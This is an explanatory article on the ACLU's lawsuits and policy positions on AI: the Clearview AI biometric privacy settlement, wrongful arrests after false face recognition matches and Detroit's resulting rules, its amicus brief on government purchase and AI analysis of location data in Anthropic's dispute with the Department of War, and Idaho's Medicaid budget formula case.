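# The ACLU and artificial intelligence: lawsuits and policy positions

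## The ACLU and its settlement with Clearview AI

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) is a nonprofit, nonpartisan membership organisation that defends constitutional rights in the United States, mostly through lawsuits. It was founded in 1920 and is based in New York. It has state affiliates, such as the ACLU of Illinois. Each affiliate is a separate corporation that shares its members with the national organisation. It lobbies its state's legislature and sues in that state, alone or with lawyers from the national office. According to the ACLU's *Complaint* (2020) against the face recognition company Clearview AI, the national and Illinois organisations had more than 35,000 dues-paying members in Illinois.

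Three national teams handle most of the ACLU's work on AI. The Speech, Privacy, and Technology Project covers face recognition and other surveillance tools, and the National Security Project covers surveillance that the government justifies on security grounds. The Racial Justice Program works on automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit. Its web page, *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence*, lists its methods as lawsuits, campaigns for mandatory audits and direct talks with technology companies. The ACLU also files complaints with regulators and amicus briefs (written arguments in other people's cases). On the day the ACLU sued Clearview, its attorney Nathan Freed Wessler promised to "double down on our work in legislatures and city councils nationwide" (Common Dreams, 2020).

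The ACLU's AI agenda covers civil rights, privacy and speech, which can conflict, as they did in *ACLU v. Clearview AI*. The company's main defence was the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, which the ACLU has spent a century defending.

### Faceprints and the Illinois law

Clearview sells face recognition searches. A customer submits a picture of a face, and the software returns the most similar faces in a database as possible matches. It does this by comparing faceprints, which are sets of numbers computed from photos of faces. According to the ACLU, software finds the face in an image, measures its features (often using about 80 points, which capture such things as the distance between the eyes and the shape of the cheekbones) and converts the measurements into a numerical value. This happens once when a face enters the database and again when a customer submits a picture for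 comparison.

Clearview built its database by copying publicly available photographs from news sites, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter and computing faceprints from them without asking the people pictured. The New York Times brought the practice to wide attention in January 2020. When the ACLU sued that May, Clearview had more than three billion faceprints. Two years later, the company claimed to have more than 10 billion and forecast 100 billion within a year, according to the ACLU's press release *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*.

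Drawing on news reports, the ACLU alleged that people at 2,228 companies, police agencies and other institutions had run nearly 500,000 Clearview searches by February 2020. It named Walmart, Bank of America and the Chicago Cubs baseball team among the users. Some police officers and company employees had 30-day free trials, though Clearview had no contract with their employers.

No federal statute plainly forbade any of this, but an Illinois law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA), arguably did. The law was prompted by the bankruptcy in late 2007 of Pay By Touch, a company that supplied fingerprint scanners to shops across the state. Legislators feared that its creditors would sell millions of fingerprint records. The ACLU of Illinois led the campaign for the law. Under the Act, before a company collects a fingerprint, an iris scan or a "scan of hand or face geometry", it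 must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a signed release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. Two exclusions later proved very important. Photographs themselves do not count as biometric identifiers, and the Act does not apply to contractors while they work for a state agency or local government.

On 28 May 2020 six organisations sued Clearview in the Circuit Court of Cook County, which covers Chicago. They were the ACLU; its Illinois affiliate; the Chicago Alliance Against Sexual Exploitation, which gives legal help to survivors of sexual violence; the Sex Workers Outreach Project Chicago, which supports current and former sex workers; the advocacy group Illinois PIRG; and Mujeres Latinas en Acción, which serves survivors of domestic violence, many of them undocumented immigrants. The choice of plaintiffs was part of the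 argument, because a woman hiding from an abuser could be identified by her face even if she changed her name. It would be hard for her to sue under her own name without revealing her identity, so the organisations sued on her behalf. They asked the court to declare Clearview's conduct illegal and stop it, but did not seek damages.

### Three defences that failed early

Before the suit was filed, Clearview had cancelled its contracts with private customers everywhere and with all customers in Illinois, including the police. In its *Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss*, filed in October 2020, Clearview argued that these changes left it working only for governments, so BIPA's contractor exemption covered it and a court had nothing left to prohibit. It also gave several independent reasons to dismiss the case.

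Clearview sought dismissal partly on jurisdiction, arguing that it was a Delaware corporation with its office in New York and that the plaintiffs' members had never dealt with it. The ACLU's *Plaintiffs' Response to Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2020) cited more than 105 public and private bodies in Illinois that had received access. The Illinois Secretary of State's office alone had run nearly 9,000 searches. Clearview had also sent a police officer in Springfield several emails, one offering a discount for bulk purchases.

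Clearview also argued that Illinois was regulating conduct in other states, since Clearview's servers were elsewhere. New York's legislature had considered four bills like BIPA and passed none, and Clearview said Illinois could not impose its policy on New York under the dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far states may burden trade across their borders. It added that most online photos don't show whether the person is from Illinois. The ACLU answered that the notice and consent at issue should take place in Illinois, where the people are, and that if server location decided the matter, a company could escape any state's privacy law by choosing where to put its machines.

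Clearview's weakest argument was about photographs. It said that because BIPA excludes photographs, it must also exclude data derived from them, and that it covers only scans of a person who is physically present. Four federal district courts had already rejected that reading. The ACLU added that nearly all face recognition works from still images, so Clearview's reading would have exempted nearly all of it from the law.

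Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson denied Clearview's motion to dismiss on 27 August 2021. She found that Clearview had enough contact with Illinois for jurisdiction, and that the complaint alleged enough to infer that the relevant conduct took place there. She characterised Clearview's point about the difficulty of sorting billions of photos as a "too big to comply" argument, according to the law firm Willkie's *BIPA claims based on photographs survives motion to dismiss* (2021). Clearview's lawyers had chosen by the oral hearing to rest on their briefs for the argument about photographs, which she took as close to a concession, according to Law Street Media's *Judge: Clearview AI Cannot Use First Amendment as Defense in ACLU's Privacy Suit*.

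### Why a free-speech organisation wanted faceprints regulated

The First Amendment defence was much more serious. Clearview described itself as a search engine that gathered public photographs, judged which ones resembled the customer's picture and reported the result. Courts have treated search engine rankings as protected opinion. Clearview also argued that people who post photos of themselves give up any claim to keep them private. It relied most on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept drug companies from buying data on doctors' prescriptions. Clearview argued that Illinois likewise could not restrict speech by cutting off the facts on which speech depends. The company also pointed out that BIPA would let it hire a huge staff to match photographs by eye, and argued that the Act forbids only the efficient way of doing the same thing.

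In a footnote to the memorandum, Clearview noted that the ACLU had repeatedly cited free speech in opposing laws against "revenge porn", the publication of sexual images without consent. Clearview questioned why the ACLU now considered privacy the stronger interest.

The ACLU answered by distinguishing between publishing a photograph and measuring the face in it. Clearview may copy public photos, republish them and say who it thinks is in them. BIPA restricts only the extraction of a biometric identifier, which the ACLU classed as conduct. Eidelman, an ACLU staff attorney who worked on the case, compared it with lifting fingerprints from public places or building DNA profiles from shed skin cells, which people don't think of as speech even when the collector plans to publish the results. She also compared it with burglary, since a thief has no constitutional right to steal documents even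 if he plans to publish them.

The fingerprint comparison seems better than the burglary one, because a burglar obtains documents wrongfully, whereas the photos Clearview used were open to anyone with a browser. Like a fingerprint, a photo can be in plain view even when the information that can be extracted from it is not. On efficiency, the ACLU replied that courts often uphold rules that make speech less efficient, such as limits on loudspeaker volume, provided that the rules do not favour one message over another.

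Some of the legal authorities the ACLU cited were awkward for it. One was *People v. Austin* (2019), in which the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a revenge porn law and warned that a broad reading of the First Amendment would endanger privacy statutes, including BIPA.

Some free-speech scholars sided with Clearview. In *Brief of Amici First Amendment Clinic at Duke Law*, Volokh and Bambauer (2020) and the Duke clinic argued, among other things, that BIPA singles out content because it requires consent only for the faceprints of humans. The ACLU replied that, by that logic, a ban on destroying draft cards would be suspect because it doesn't cover playing cards. It was referring to *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), the Supreme Court draft-card case that supplied the test the ACLU wanted applied.

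The choice of test largely decided the outcome. Clearview asked for strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. It requires a law to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly tailored to that interest. *O'Brien* sets a less demanding test, known as intermediate scrutiny. The state must have the power to pass the law, and the law must further an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and burden speech no more than necessary.

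Judge Meyerson applied the lower standard and found that BIPA met it. She did not treat faceprinting as mere conduct. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief for the plaintiffs, quotes her as holding that it "involves expression and its predicates, which are entitled to some First Amendment protection", and EFF agreed. JURIST's *Illinois court denies Clearview AI's motion to dismiss privacy lawsuit* (2021) reproduces a passage in which she reasoned that the Act targets faceprinting for its risks to privacy and security, regardless of what a faceprint might express, and that Clearview may still proceed with consent. She answered the complaint that requiring consent would ruin the company's business model by saying that Clearview had "forged ahead and blindly created billions of faceprints".

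The ruling favoured the ACLU, but it was limited. The judge did not find that Clearview had broken the law, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true. The parties then settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning in this case. A federal court hearing separate class actions rejected the same four arguments about free speech, out-of-state conduct, interstate commerce and photographs, according to Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI*.

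### What Clearview agreed to

The parties filed their settlement on 9 May 2022, and the judge signed the consent order on 11 May. The summaries that both sides gave to the press leave out a good deal of the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* with Clearview.

| Term | Whom or what it covers | How long |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the faceprint database, paid or free | Private companies and individuals anywhere in the US, and government employees acting outside their official role | Permanent, unless the law changes |
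| No access to the database | Illinois state and local agencies, including police, their employees and their contractors in Illinois, and all private entities in Illinois | Five years |
| Filtering of photos with Illinois location data | Search results | Five years |
| Opt-out form | Illinois residents | No fixed end |

Despite the permanent ban, Clearview may still give a private party access if it follows BIPA's notice and consent rules or if one of the Act's exemptions applies. The ban also ends if a material change in federal, state or local law would allow such access. Federal agencies, even those with offices in Illinois, and the governments of other states may continue to buy access.

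Within Illinois, the five-year limits are stricter than BIPA itself because they bar Clearview from using the law's contractor exemption to sell to the police, or its other exemptions to sell to certain kinds of business. The limits end on 11 May 2027, five years after the entry of the order. Clearview could then offer its database to Illinois police again without anyone's consent. The plaintiffs have promised not to sue over the practices in the case as long as Clearview complies. They can ask the court to loosen that promise only if the five years have passed and a new law restricts Clearview's dealings with Illinois agencies.

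To opt out, an Illinois resident uploads a photograph, which Clearview uses to block that person from search results and future collection "to the best of Clearview's ability". The block also applies to police searches. Clearview paid $50,000 to advertise the opt-out form. BIPA requires the company to ask for consent first, but the opt-out process shifts the burden to residents, who have to find out about Clearview and send it another picture.

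The filter looks weak because it depends on location data, which most social media sites strip from images before posting them, as the ACLU noted in its complaint. It will therefore miss many photos of people in Illinois. In 2020, the ACLU dismissed similar voluntary measures as unlikely to make much difference.

Clearview agreed that, once its duty to preserve evidence in other lawsuits ended, it would delete the faceprints it had made before it stopped serving private customers. In the same paragraph of the settlement, the plaintiffs acknowledge that Clearview will re-create those faceprints, or already has, under the exemption for government contractors, and that doing so does not breach the settlement. The deletion therefore seems to achieve little for a person whose photo is still online.

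Clearview admitted no fault, and the consent order records that the court made no final determination on the merits. The company paid $250,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal fees.

### Who won

Both sides claimed victory. Clearview's lawyer Lee Wolosky called the settlement "a huge win" and said the company would make no changes to its business model, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*. His colleague Floyd Abrams, a well-known First Amendment lawyer, added that the deal did not bar anything the company was doing at the time. The ACLU's Wessler said that Clearview could no longer treat biometric identifiers as "an unrestricted source of profit".

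The 2022 settlement's ban on private access changed little for Clearview at the time, because the company had given up its private customers two years earlier. But Clearview could have reversed that voluntary policy at any time, while the ban is a court order that the plaintiffs can enforce. This is a real loss of options for a start-up that had once given free trials to retailers, banks and wealthy individuals. Still, the ACLU won less than it asked for. It had wanted Clearview to delete the faceprints of Illinois residents and stop making new ones without consent, and the agreement secures neither in any lasting way. The settlement's largest gain is arguably outside Illinois, since the ban also benefits people in states with no biometric privacy law.

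The ACLU's settlement paid nothing to the people in the database. Their claims for money were part of the federal class actions, but Clearview could not afford to pay them. *Moving ahead*, an analysis by the law firm Constangy, describes the solution that a federal judge in Illinois approved. Class members received a 23 percent stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million at the company's January 2024 valuation of $225 million. They collect if Clearview goes public or is sold, or they can sell their right to the stake. They may instead demand 17 percent of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval, an option that expires on 30 September 2027. The deal does not restrict Clearview's conduct, and people who objected to being in the database will generally receive more if the business grows.

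Clearview has continued its government work, which the ACLU settlement did not restrict outside Illinois. Because the company is privately held and need not publish its revenue, individual contracts give the best view of this business. Its claim of 10 billion faceprints is more than four years old. In July 2026, Tim Cushing of the blog Techdirt counted Clearview among the surveillance products on which Immigration and Customs Enforcement spends money. Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement*, found that Clearview was already in use at the Bureau of Indian Affairs before the bureau gave notice that it wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations.

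Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a Clearview prototype that could extend a face search into automated research on a person's online identity, background and associates. The 2022 agreement does not limit how police outside Illinois use search results, although police reliance on face searches, using Clearview's software and other software, has led to wrongful arrests.

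## Government use of AI: face recognition arrests and mass surveillance

A face recognition search ranks the faces in a database by their resemblance to the picture police submit, called the probe image. Some face always ranks first, even when the person in the picture is not in the database and every candidate is therefore the wrong person. In Detroit, an examiner checks the candidates by eye, comparing the shapes and proportions of facial features, according to the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025).

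A larger database holds more strangers who resemble the person in the picture. In 2018, the ACLU used Amazon's face recognition service, Rekognition, to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 publicly available arrest photos. The software wrongly matched 28 members, about one in 19, in more than 13 million comparisons. If each of the 28 had one false match, the software erred about twice per million comparisons. At that rate, a search of ten million photos would return about 20 false matches.

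Amazon replied that the ACLU had left the similarity threshold, the minimum score that counts as a match, at its default of 80 percent. The company said it advised police to use at least 95 percent, a figure it soon raised to 99. It ran its own test at 99 percent on more than 850,000 faces and reported no false matches. Amazon's criticism of the ACLU's headline number was fair, but a high threshold also hides true matches when the photo being searched is poor, so police looking for leads have a reason to lower it or do without one. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, told the news site Gizmodo in 2019 that it set no threshold.

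### The arrest of Robert Williams

In 2018 someone stole several watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, its page on the resulting lawsuit, describes what followed. Police sent a blurry still from the shop's surveillance video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an expired driving licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from the suburb of Farmington Hills. Detroit police put the photo in a lineup and showed it to a loss-prevention contractor for the shop. The contractor, who had not been there on the day of the theft and knew the thief only from the same poor video, picked Williams.

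A detective then applied for an arrest warrant and, according to the ACLU, left out facts that would have shown the magistrate that neither the search result nor the lineup was reliable. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours in an overcrowded, dirty cell. This was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest in the United States to follow a false face recognition match.

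The ACLU, its Michigan affiliate and a University of Michigan law clinic sued the detective, the city and the police chief in April 2021. They alleged that the detective had misled the magistrate, and that the city had no face recognition policy at the time of the search and had not trained its officers on the technology's dangers. The police department told Michigan Public (*It didn't make sense at all*, 2024) that general technology policies had guided its officers at the time and that it had since changed its face recognition rules.

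The lineup was the critical step because it made one piece of evidence look like two. An ordinary lineup tests a suspicion that arose in some other way, such as from finding the suspect with the stolen goods. If that suspicion is wrong, there is no particular reason to expect the suspect to look more like the culprit than the others in the lineup do. But a face recognition search picks someone because they resemble the culprit. A witness who then chooses that person over five others has mostly confirmed the resemblance, and would probably have made the same choice whether the person was guilty or innocent. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) calls this a "rigged lineup". The problem was worse in Williams's case because the contractor and the software had both worked from the same video.

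Since 2019, Detroit had allowed police to use a face recognition match only as a lead, never as the sole basis for an arrest, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. Yet in February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for robbery and carjacking after another false match and another lineup. Prosecutors dropped the case a month later. Officers could apparently satisfy the rule by counting the lineup as the additional evidence.

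### What Detroit agreed to

The parties settled in June 2024, so no court decided whether the police had violated Williams's rights. The agreement, attached to the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024), contains no admission of liability. The city paid Williams $300,000 (White, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024) and paid legal fees.

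| Stage | What happened to Williams | Rules under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Blurry still from a shoplifting case | Only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion; examiners must reject unsuitable images |
| Witness | Contractor who had seen only the video | Someone who saw the suspect in person |
| Lineup | Built on the search result | Independent, reliable evidence must come first; the lineup may not include the photo that the search returned |
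| Warrant | Left out facts about reliability, according to the ACLU | Needs evidence beyond the match and the lineup, and approval from two commanding officers |

The officer who runs a lineup must not know which person is the suspect, must show the photos one at a time and may not tell the witness that police used face recognition. A different photo of the same innocent lookalike still resembles the culprit, so banning the original photo helps only a little. Requiring independent evidence before the lineup helps much more, because police must then check their suspicion against something other than appearance.

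Examiners must also record the flaws in the probe image and how many other photos of the same person the database holds. The number of photos could help a defendant, because a match is weaker than it looks if the database held five photos of him and the search returned only one. Police must give these records to prosecutors whenever someone is charged, and defence lawyers may then obtain them. All officers must receive training on the new rules, with more detailed training for investigators who use searches. Until June 2028, the court can enforce the agreement and the city may not propose changes that weaken its protections.

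The department also had 180 days to audit arrests and warrants that followed a face recognition lead between February 2017 and August 2023. Where police had no independent evidence, they must notify the prosecutor. The agreement does not require them to publish the results or tell the people they arrested. This is a serious gap. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told the Associated Press that people in this position often face heavy pressure to plead guilty. In April 2026 a police spokesperson told BridgeDetroit that the audit was complete but could not immediately supply a summary of its findings, so the public still did not know how many other cases rested on a face recognition match and a lineup.

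Detroit police ran about 100 face recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, and only one of those nine produced a lead. The department credits the stricter rules for the decline. It says its reports include searches that the state police run on its behalf, so the decline does not seem to come from passing the work to another agency. The department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) counts no searches that breached policy between January and mid-September 2025, though nobody outside the department appears to have checked that count.

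### Florida and Nevada

By June 2026 the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongfully arrested after relying on false face recognition matches. One of them was Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. On 10 June the ACLU and its Florida affiliate sued the Jacksonville Beach police, two sheriff's offices and two officers on his behalf.

The allegations closely resemble the Williams case. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026), police were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. A sheriff's office employee ran grainy surveillance photos through a statewide system, which returned Dillon as a possible match, and a restaurant employee picked him out of a lineup. Police used the match and the lineup identification to get a warrant and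 arrested him in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

The suit also alleges that police withheld evidence in Dillon's favour. A McDonald's employee had described the suspect as a "regular", but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away and had told police that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. A search of licence plate reader records did not find his car near the restaurant around that time. If the ACLU's account is right, Detroit's rules would have blocked the warrant, because police had no evidence against him beyond the match and the lineup. Dillon wants damages and changes to the agencies' policies.

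Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after the Peppermill casino's face recognition system flagged him. In September 2026, the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, joined his lawsuit, as Burt reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (2026). A rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest might have helped Killinger, but limits on when police may run a face recognition search would not have, because the casino ran it.

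### The case for keeping searches

Police departments defend face recognition as a source of leads that officers must then check. After Woodruff's arrest, James White, then Detroit's police chief, blamed the detective's work and called the technology "a valuable tool to be used appropriately", BridgeDetroit reported. The Michigan State Police argue that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, making investigations slower and more expensive and putting the public at greater risk.

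Evidence that face recognition searches reduce crime is weaker. Biometric Update's *Detroit police sued over alleged facial recognition use in another wrongful arrest* cites two researchers affiliated with Georgia State University, who found that homicide rates had fallen significantly in places where police use face recognition. But police forces that buy this software may also differ from others in many ways that affect homicide rates. Detroit has no figures on how often its searches led to an arrest or conviction, so it is hard to judge what the city lost when it nearly stopped doing searches.

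The software has become much more accurate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests it, found in 2018 that the best algorithms failed to find the right person in about 0.2 percent of searches, down from 4 percent in 2014, and the leading products have improved since. In 2019 NIST also found that many algorithms produced more false matches for Black and Asian faces when comparing two photos, often by a factor of 10 to 100. In database searches, Black women had the highest rates of false matches, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups.

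These tests don't measure how often police searches go wrong. A detective may start with a dim image of someone who is not in the database, and a person then chooses among the candidates the software returns. When the culprit is missing from a large database, a better algorithm will find a closer lookalike, who is more likely to fool a witness in a lineup.

This makes the ACLU's argument about procedure stronger than its argument that the technology is unreliable. Some of the technology's defenders accept much of the criticism of procedure. Biometric Update, a trade publication, blames the police in *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, which reports on a Washington Post investigation that found American police regularly make arrests based on a match alone.

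The ACLU still wants police to stop using face recognition altogether. According to the ACLU of Michigan, Wessler said when the Williams settlement was announced that lawmakers could prevent abuses most effectively by banning police use, as Boston, Minneapolis and San Francisco had done. He recommended Detroit's rules for places without a ban. Another ACLU attorney, Ramis Wadood, welcomed the fall in Detroit's searches but said the number should be zero.

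Settling for rules has a drawback, because a police force can now cite the ACLU's praise when it argues against a ban. White told Metro Times, a Detroit newspaper, that the new policy would serve as a "national best practice and model". Still, the rules seem to have come close to the result the ACLU wanted. A search is much less useful to a detective who must find independent evidence anyway, and Detroit's searches fell to nine a year without a ban.

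### Data that agencies can buy

Face recognition searches usually begin with a particular crime. But federal agencies can buy records about millions of people they do not suspect of anything, and the ACLU fears that AI will let them examine those records in bulk. It raised this concern in an amicus brief in *Anthropic v. Department of War*.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had refused to let the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that purports to stop anyone from using the company's tools in work for the department. Anthropic sued, claiming that the department was retaliating against it for its speech. Although the ACLU had opposed Clearview's First Amendment defence, it supported Anthropic's speech claim in a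 brief filed on 16 March with the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on technology policy.

The brief, attached to the ACLU and CDT's *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), begins with data brokers, companies that collect and sell information from phone apps, websites and public records. In a 2021 memo, the Defense Intelligence Agency acknowledged that it had been buying location data from American smartphones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only internal approval to search the data. U.S. Special Operations Command bought access to Locate X, which lets a user draw a shape on a map and see which tracked phones are inside it and where else each has been. Military customers also bought data from dating apps and a Muslim prayer app, and several parts of the Defense Department have bought records that can reveal which websites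 people visit.

The ACLU and CDT argue that AI makes such data far more revealing. A purchased file may trace the movements of thousands of phones without naming their owners. A human analyst could identify a phone's owner from where it is kept at night, but would have to repeat the work for each phone. AI can do this for whole datasets and combine the results with browsing records and social media posts. The labour involved used to limit how many people an agency could examine closely, and AI could remove that limit.

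The evidence for the purchases is strong because much of it comes from the agencies' own memos and letters. There is less evidence of how the agencies use AI. The brief gives some examples, such as a Customs and Border Protection program that analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop. But the ACLU and CDT acknowledge that the public knows relatively little about how the government now uses these tools, and much of their argument is about what could happen.

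Their legal argument explains why Anthropic would not accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". The Stored Communications Act of 1986 requires agencies to get a warrant, court order or subpoena to demand certain data from communications companies, but it does not cover data brokers. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needed a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency reads the ruling narrowly, as not covering purchases. On that view, an agency can buy data that it would need a warrant to demand.

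The two groups also distrust the word "lawful" when the executive branch interprets it in secret. A law passed after the 2001 terrorist attacks let the government demand business records "relevant" to an investigation, and for nearly a decade the National Security Agency relied on that word to collect records of virtually every phone call in the country. People who challenge such programs in court often fail because they cannot prove that the government watched them or because the government invokes state secrets. The ACLU was counsel in the two cases that the brief cites on this point.

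Citing press reports, the ACLU and CDT note that Anthropic has not objected to the use of its tools on information collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. That information may include Americans' communications with foreigners, collected without a warrant. They say this raises "important questions" about where Anthropic has drawn its line.

### Who should set the limits

In April, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed a brief supporting the government. Its chief legal affairs officer, Leigh Ann O'Neill, argued in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* (2026) that a company that sells to the military cannot then decide when the country may use its technology for defence, and that those decisions belong to constitutionally accountable officials.

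This objection is serious because voters cannot remove Anthropic's managers, who could also change the company's limits whenever they liked. But accountability works badly when officials interpret the law in secret and courts rarely review what they do. The government could also have bought its AI from another supplier. The ACLU and CDT object that it went further and punished Anthropic for its position.

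In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case went on, noting that the dispute involved "vital AI technology during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found that the department had enough evidence to conclude that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. It also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not let the government blacklist a company as a risk for openly enforcing limits on its product.

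In a separate lawsuit over a parallel designation, District Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, finding that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government. That ruling was still in effect when the appeals court issued its decision. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

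Even a win for Anthropic would not stop agencies from buying location data or analysing it with another company's AI. To stop the purchases, the ACLU supports the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. According to the ACLU, the bill would prevent agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never voted on it. The bill would not restrict the use of AI, so agencies could still use it to analyse public social media posts or communications that they intercept abroad.

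## Idaho's formula for Medicaid budgets

Government algorithms can also harm people who provide their information willingly. Every year, assessors ask adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho how much help they need with things like eating and dressing. A formula converts the answers into a limit on what the state will spend on each person's care. In 2011 many of those limits fell sharply, and the state would not explain why. The ACLU of Idaho and a Boise law firm sued in federal court in January 2012. In that case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the court ruled in 2016 that the formula was unconstitutional, but the state still had no replacement in early 2026.

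The programme is part of Medicaid, the public health insurance that the federal government and the states jointly fund for people with low incomes or disabilities. Its roughly 4,000 participants qualify for institutional care but choose to live at home or in the community, where Medicaid pays for services such as nursing, transport and support at work. Each participant receives an annual budget and then draws up a plan of services that must fit within it.

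In July 2011 the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare changed the formula, saying it wanted to take account of participants' living situations. Judge Milan Smith, writing for a federal appeals court in *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), called several of the changes "dramatic". The starting amount for every calculation fell from $54,965.65 to $24,476.75, and the formula no longer counted a need for help with mobility. The department also changed the other amounts in the formula, so budgets did not all fall by the roughly $30,000 difference. A 26-year-old man who needed help feeding himself lost 27 percent of his assistance, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *Injunction will restore over $16 million in assistance to adults* (2014). The department sent each person a letter with the new figure, explaining only that it came from an inventory of needs and a review of the case file.

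Richard Eppink, the affiliate's legal director, expected a simple case. He told Stanley (2017), in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*, that when he asked the department how it had calculated the figures, it said the formula was a trade secret. The claim was odd, since trade secrets protect businesses from competitors and the department had built the formula to run a public programme. By Eppink's account, Judge B. Lynn Winmill took only a couple of weeks after the filing to order the state to disclose the formula. The judge considered it a blatant violation of due process to cut someone's care by $20,000 a year for a secret reason.

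In March 2012 the two sides agreed to an injunction, a court order that kept the plaintiffs' services at their earlier level until the department gave them proper notice of any cut. Two years later, Judge Winmill let the case proceed as a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position and extended the injunction to the whole programme. By 2016 the injunction was restoring about $30 million of assistance a year, according to the ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare*. A partial settlement also gave participants and the public the right to inspect and copy the department's methods for setting budgets.

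### The arithmetic and the data

The secret formula turned out to be a statistical model in an Excel spreadsheet, with no machine learning. The department had used past records to estimate what people with particular characteristics would need. An assessor filled in a form of about six pages, and the spreadsheet added or subtracted a fixed sum for each relevant answer.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives the example of a plaintiff called K.C. Her calculation started at $24,476.75. The spreadsheet subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, which brought the total to $30,167.94. Her other answers then raised or lowered that total to produce her final budget.

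Anyone with a copy of such a formula can see how much each answer changes the budget. The accuracy of those amounts depends on the records used to calculate them, and the department lost most of its records.

| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| Participant records from 2009 and 2010 | 3,512 |
| After the department discarded those that were plainly wrong | About 2,200 |
| Loaded into the statistical software | 998 |
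| Usable by the software | 733 |

Some of the errors were obvious. One record gave a participant's budget as $24 million, and 643 records had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the department's systems. The software could not use 265 of the records that the department loaded. Nobody found out why at the time, but a later analysis showed that they lacked crucial assessment data.

Judge Winmill wrote that 66 percent of the original sample went unused, but that seems to be a percentage of the records left after the first discard. About 79 percent of all 3,512 records went unused.

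The department replied that the final sample was still statistically significant. The judge answered that so many known errors pointed to unknown ones and to poor quality control. A more basic problem is that a large sample can still be unrepresentative. A sample of 733 could be enough if those people resembled everyone else in the programme, but the department's own analyst found that the region around Caldwell was substantially underrepresented, probably because of a change in how it kept records.

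The department's own staff expected the formula to set some budgets too low. The analyst put the share at up to 10 percent of participants, and a programme manager said about 15 percent had budgets that "may need to be enhanced". The programme then had about 3,600 participants, so those shares would be 360 to 540 people. These were rough estimates, because the department had never checked how many budgets were insufficient. The department pointed out that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed. Judge Winmill found this irrelevant, since average spending can be below budget even when hundreds of people have budgets that are too low.

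Until the department abolished the step, participants could ask a human reviewer to reconsider their budgets, and 62 percent of the reconsidered budgets rose. The people who asked may not have been typical, since those with the most obvious shortfalls had the most reason to ask, so the formula did not necessarily set budgets too low for most participants. But reviewers raised budgets so often that they were clearly finding problems with the formula's results.

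The department knew it needed to recalibrate the formula every year but had not done so. The programme manager testified that the department had always intended to test the formula regularly and had stopped on legal advice during the lawsuit.

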